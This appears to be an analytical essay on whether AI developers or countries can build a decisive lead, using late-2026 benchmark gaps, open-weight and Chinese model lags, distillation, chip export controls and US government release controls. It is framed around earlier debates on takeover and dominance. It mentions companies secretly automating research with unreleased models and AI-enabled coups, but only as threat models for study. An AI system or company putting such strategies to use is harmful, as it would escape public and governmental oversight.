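Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's three-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at that rate.

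Leads of this size do not last. In an earlier analysis of the same scores, Google's position varied from about half a month ahead of the overall trend to seven months behind it, and OpenAI's from one and a half months ahead to nearly six months behind. Google looked far behind in early September 2026, when its best new model scored 157, but it was almost level by the end of the month, when its partners were using one that scored 166. The jump exaggerates how fast Google was improving, because the first model belonged to its cheaper Flash series.

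### Open models and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete.

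Eight points in four months is a faster pace than 14 points a year. Progress may have sped up in 2026, or the averages may be misleading because companies release models at irregular intervals. At the faster pace, Google's three-point gap in October would have equaled about six weeks of progress.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for individual models, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

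In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on the same date, 3 December 2026. He did not take this very seriously, because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. The average proved the better guide, as open models were following closely but were not about to catch up.

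The gap between countries is longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Estimates differ partly because two models seldom have the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can compare a Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one, or a smooth curve through all the American models.

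The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. In March OpenAI had released a model that scored 157, and in April one that scored 162. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore puts the gap at six to seven months. This is wider than the general gap, and it matters for dominance because hacking is one of the abilities that a leading project could use against its rivals.

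### Models nobody outside has seen

All these figures compare publicly available models. Companies have better models they have not released, and outsiders know little about how much better they are. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners about two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026, but the public could not use a model of that class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June.

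*Are Chinese AI models actually catching up?* summarises one speaker's estimate that internal American models are four to six months ahead of released ones. Outsiders can't check this estimate. If it is right, adding it to Raschka's three-month gap puts Kimi K3.1 Pro seven to nine months behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, though Moonshot may have unreleased models too.

| Comparison | Size of the lead |
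|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI over Google, October 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Closed over open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Closed over open-weight models, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Closed over open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| American over Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Internal over released American models (one speaker's estimate) | 4 to 6 months |

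Kokotajlo's 2019 argument required a lead equivalent to 30 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. A seven-month lead meets that standard if progress is about 50 times as fast, which is in the middle of Christiano's range of 10 to 100. An 11-week lead would require progress about 140 times as fast, which is above that range. By this standard, the United States has a lead that could matter in a soft takeoff. No American company has such a lead over its closest domestic rivals unless its unreleased models are much further ahead than its released ones.

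The 2021 correction predicts that leads get shorter in time when everyone speeds up and most progress is public. Epoch AI earlier put the average open-weight gap at three months and about 7 points, and its newer average is four months and 8 points. These figures are a weak test of the correction, because the difference is small and Epoch finds that the best score has risen steadily since September 2024. A sharp speedup in progress would allow a better test. If the gap then stayed at about four months, followers might need a fixed number of months to copy a new model, or the leading companies might be making so much of their progress in private that public research no longer closed the gap.

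### The same kind of discovery in two laboratories

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had made the discoveries separately in the preceding months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. The companies have told the American government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

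This is a serious problem for the toy model of 2019, in which a project's discoveries stay private until someone leaks them. Here, two companies had kept a very valuable discovery secret, and each turned out to have a competitor that had found something similar. If models of about equal ability can find the same things, a leader's private stock of ideas is worth less than its size suggests, because a rival can find them with its own model in a few months without stealing them.

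But the announcement does not show how close the two companies were. They may have found different weaknesses, or one may have been several months ahead, which would be a long time if it had wanted to use the discovery instead of reporting it. Even if they worked separately, one may have influenced the other indirectly, since a rumour that such weaknesses exist would be enough to make another laboratory look for them. A coincidence like this is also more likely to become public than a discovery made by only one company, which could keep it secret, so that nobody would count it as evidence that one company can lead.

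The companies do not expect to be alone for long. They note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, they might have models this capable by the middle of 2027, about when the two companies finish the move.

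The episode also fits Jones's point about weak links. AI has become able to damage systems that much of the world relies on, in a year when the world economy grew by 3.1 per cent. A company that kept such a discovery secret would have had a real advantage over rivals and governments, long before any four-year doubling of world output.

### Secrecy paid for by sales

In 2019, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet", Christiano thought they would have to sell to keep up, and Wei Dai suggested selling access to AI while keeping the methods secret.

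The companies have mostly done what Wei Dai described. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. The companies with closed models sell the models' answers but keep the weights private. They also raise money from outsiders. Anthropic, for example, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that the arrangement leaves its founders with a majority of the votes on most matters.

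Kokotajlo was right that companies would keep more and more to themselves. They withhold their cryptographic methods, and they now use some of their best models internally for a time before selling them. But they still publish test scores, compete for first place in rankings and announce discoveries, so rivals learn what is possible.

Christiano was right that selling would pay for the research. But we cannot prove from the rankings that sellers progress faster, because a company that sold nothing would not appear in them. Anthropic's annual revenue is far more than DeepMind lost in 2019. If a company with that much revenue stopped selling, it would need investors to replace tens of billions of dollars a year.

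Competition also limits how long a company can hold back its best work. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60 per cent as much. Cloutier and colleagues think the leading open models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. They report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice as many as OpenAI's developer service was processing at the end of March.

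Suppose a company kept each new model to itself for four months longer than its competitors did. By the time the model went on sale, customers could download one about as good. The company would lose much of the income it needs to stay ahead, unless the developers of downloadable models also slowed down. They might slow down a little, because they couldn't learn from the withheld model, but they could still learn from other companies' closed models. So a company can hoard its best model for a few months, but probably not for the several years that Kokotajlo's original argument required.

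According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Kokotajlo suggested in his exchange with Davidson that a company might sell only its second-best AI, but that product would quickly lose most of its value.

This limit depends on close followers. It would weaken if open-weight developers ran out of money or chips, or if a company needed only a few months of secrecy because its AI was already improving itself very fast.

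### Trying to stop technology from spreading

Followers can keep up by distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported. Reuters quoted an American official who thought distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

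A company with millions of customers cannot easily prevent distillation, because any answer it sells could be used to train another model. This is a drawback of Wei Dai's model, since training on a language model's answers, unlike training on search results, can reproduce some of the original system's ability. Secrecy about methods therefore protects a lead less well than he suggested in 2019.

Open-weight releases spread technology faster still. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Mozilla reports that the American government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Around the same time, a major American laboratory returned to publishing them. The government might have had trouble defending a ban anyway. Thorlin (2026)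 argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate such models.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because they can't be copied like files. Stewart cites Epoch AI research that found China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. He also reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

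Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips in foreign data centres.

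Under Raschka's method, a model's gap grows by a day every day until its developer releases a better one. If Moonshot's next models also come out about two months behind, and it releases one every six months, the gap varies between two and eight months and averages five. With a release every 12 months, it varies between 2 and 14 months and averages eight. Other Chinese developers would release some models in between, but the rule would affect them as well. A company with fewer chips might also be further behind on the day of each release.

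So the chip rule could add a few months to the American lead. It would not help one American company get ahead of another, since they all buy chips under the same rules. Attempts to stop diffusion are producing a lead for a country, which Christiano thought plausible in 2019.

### A government intervenes

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about whether a company could become dominant while a government was able to stop it. The American government showed how quickly it could act on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models about three days after Fable 5 came out. Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. The controls removed both models from public access until 1 July.

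Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government early access to their best models. The order described the arrangement as voluntary, with no licensing requirement. But on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this. The wider release had to wait for the administration's approval, which Axios reported on 8 July.

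Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. Although the centre is a critic of the administration, it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, given the model's hacking abilities. It mainly objects that nobody outside can see the rules. The administration finished its framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework.

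These events make it less likely that a company could outgrow its own government unnoticed. Officials recognised one model's importance within two months of hearing about it and took it off the market in a day. AI revenue was then a tiny fraction of world output, so officials did not need an economic boom to alert them, although Christiano's account might suggest they would.

However, the government restricted who could use the models, not what Anthropic did with them internally. A company trying to get ahead by automating its research doesn't need to release anything, and a delay even gives it more time with better AI than the public has. The early access that companies now give the government is more useful as a check on them, because it lets officials see a model before it goes on sale. Early access would not help if a company kept its best model permanently to itself and told nobody about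 it.

The same powers could also help one company to dominate. A president who decides which models are released, and when, can delay one developer's models and approve another's. The Center for American Progress imagines him favouring a company in which he or his family has invested, or giving his own party early access before an election. It also points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after Anthropic's negotiations with the department broke down. Forethought's work on coups describes a similar danger, in which a few people have sole access to the best AI, but here the head of government might choose those people.

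A government that wants its country to lead also has reasons to restrict AI companies lightly. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs. So far the delays have been short compared with the average American lead of seven months. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 had a restricted release for about 12. A restriction lasting half a year would be more serious, since a company might lose its customers to models that anyone can download.
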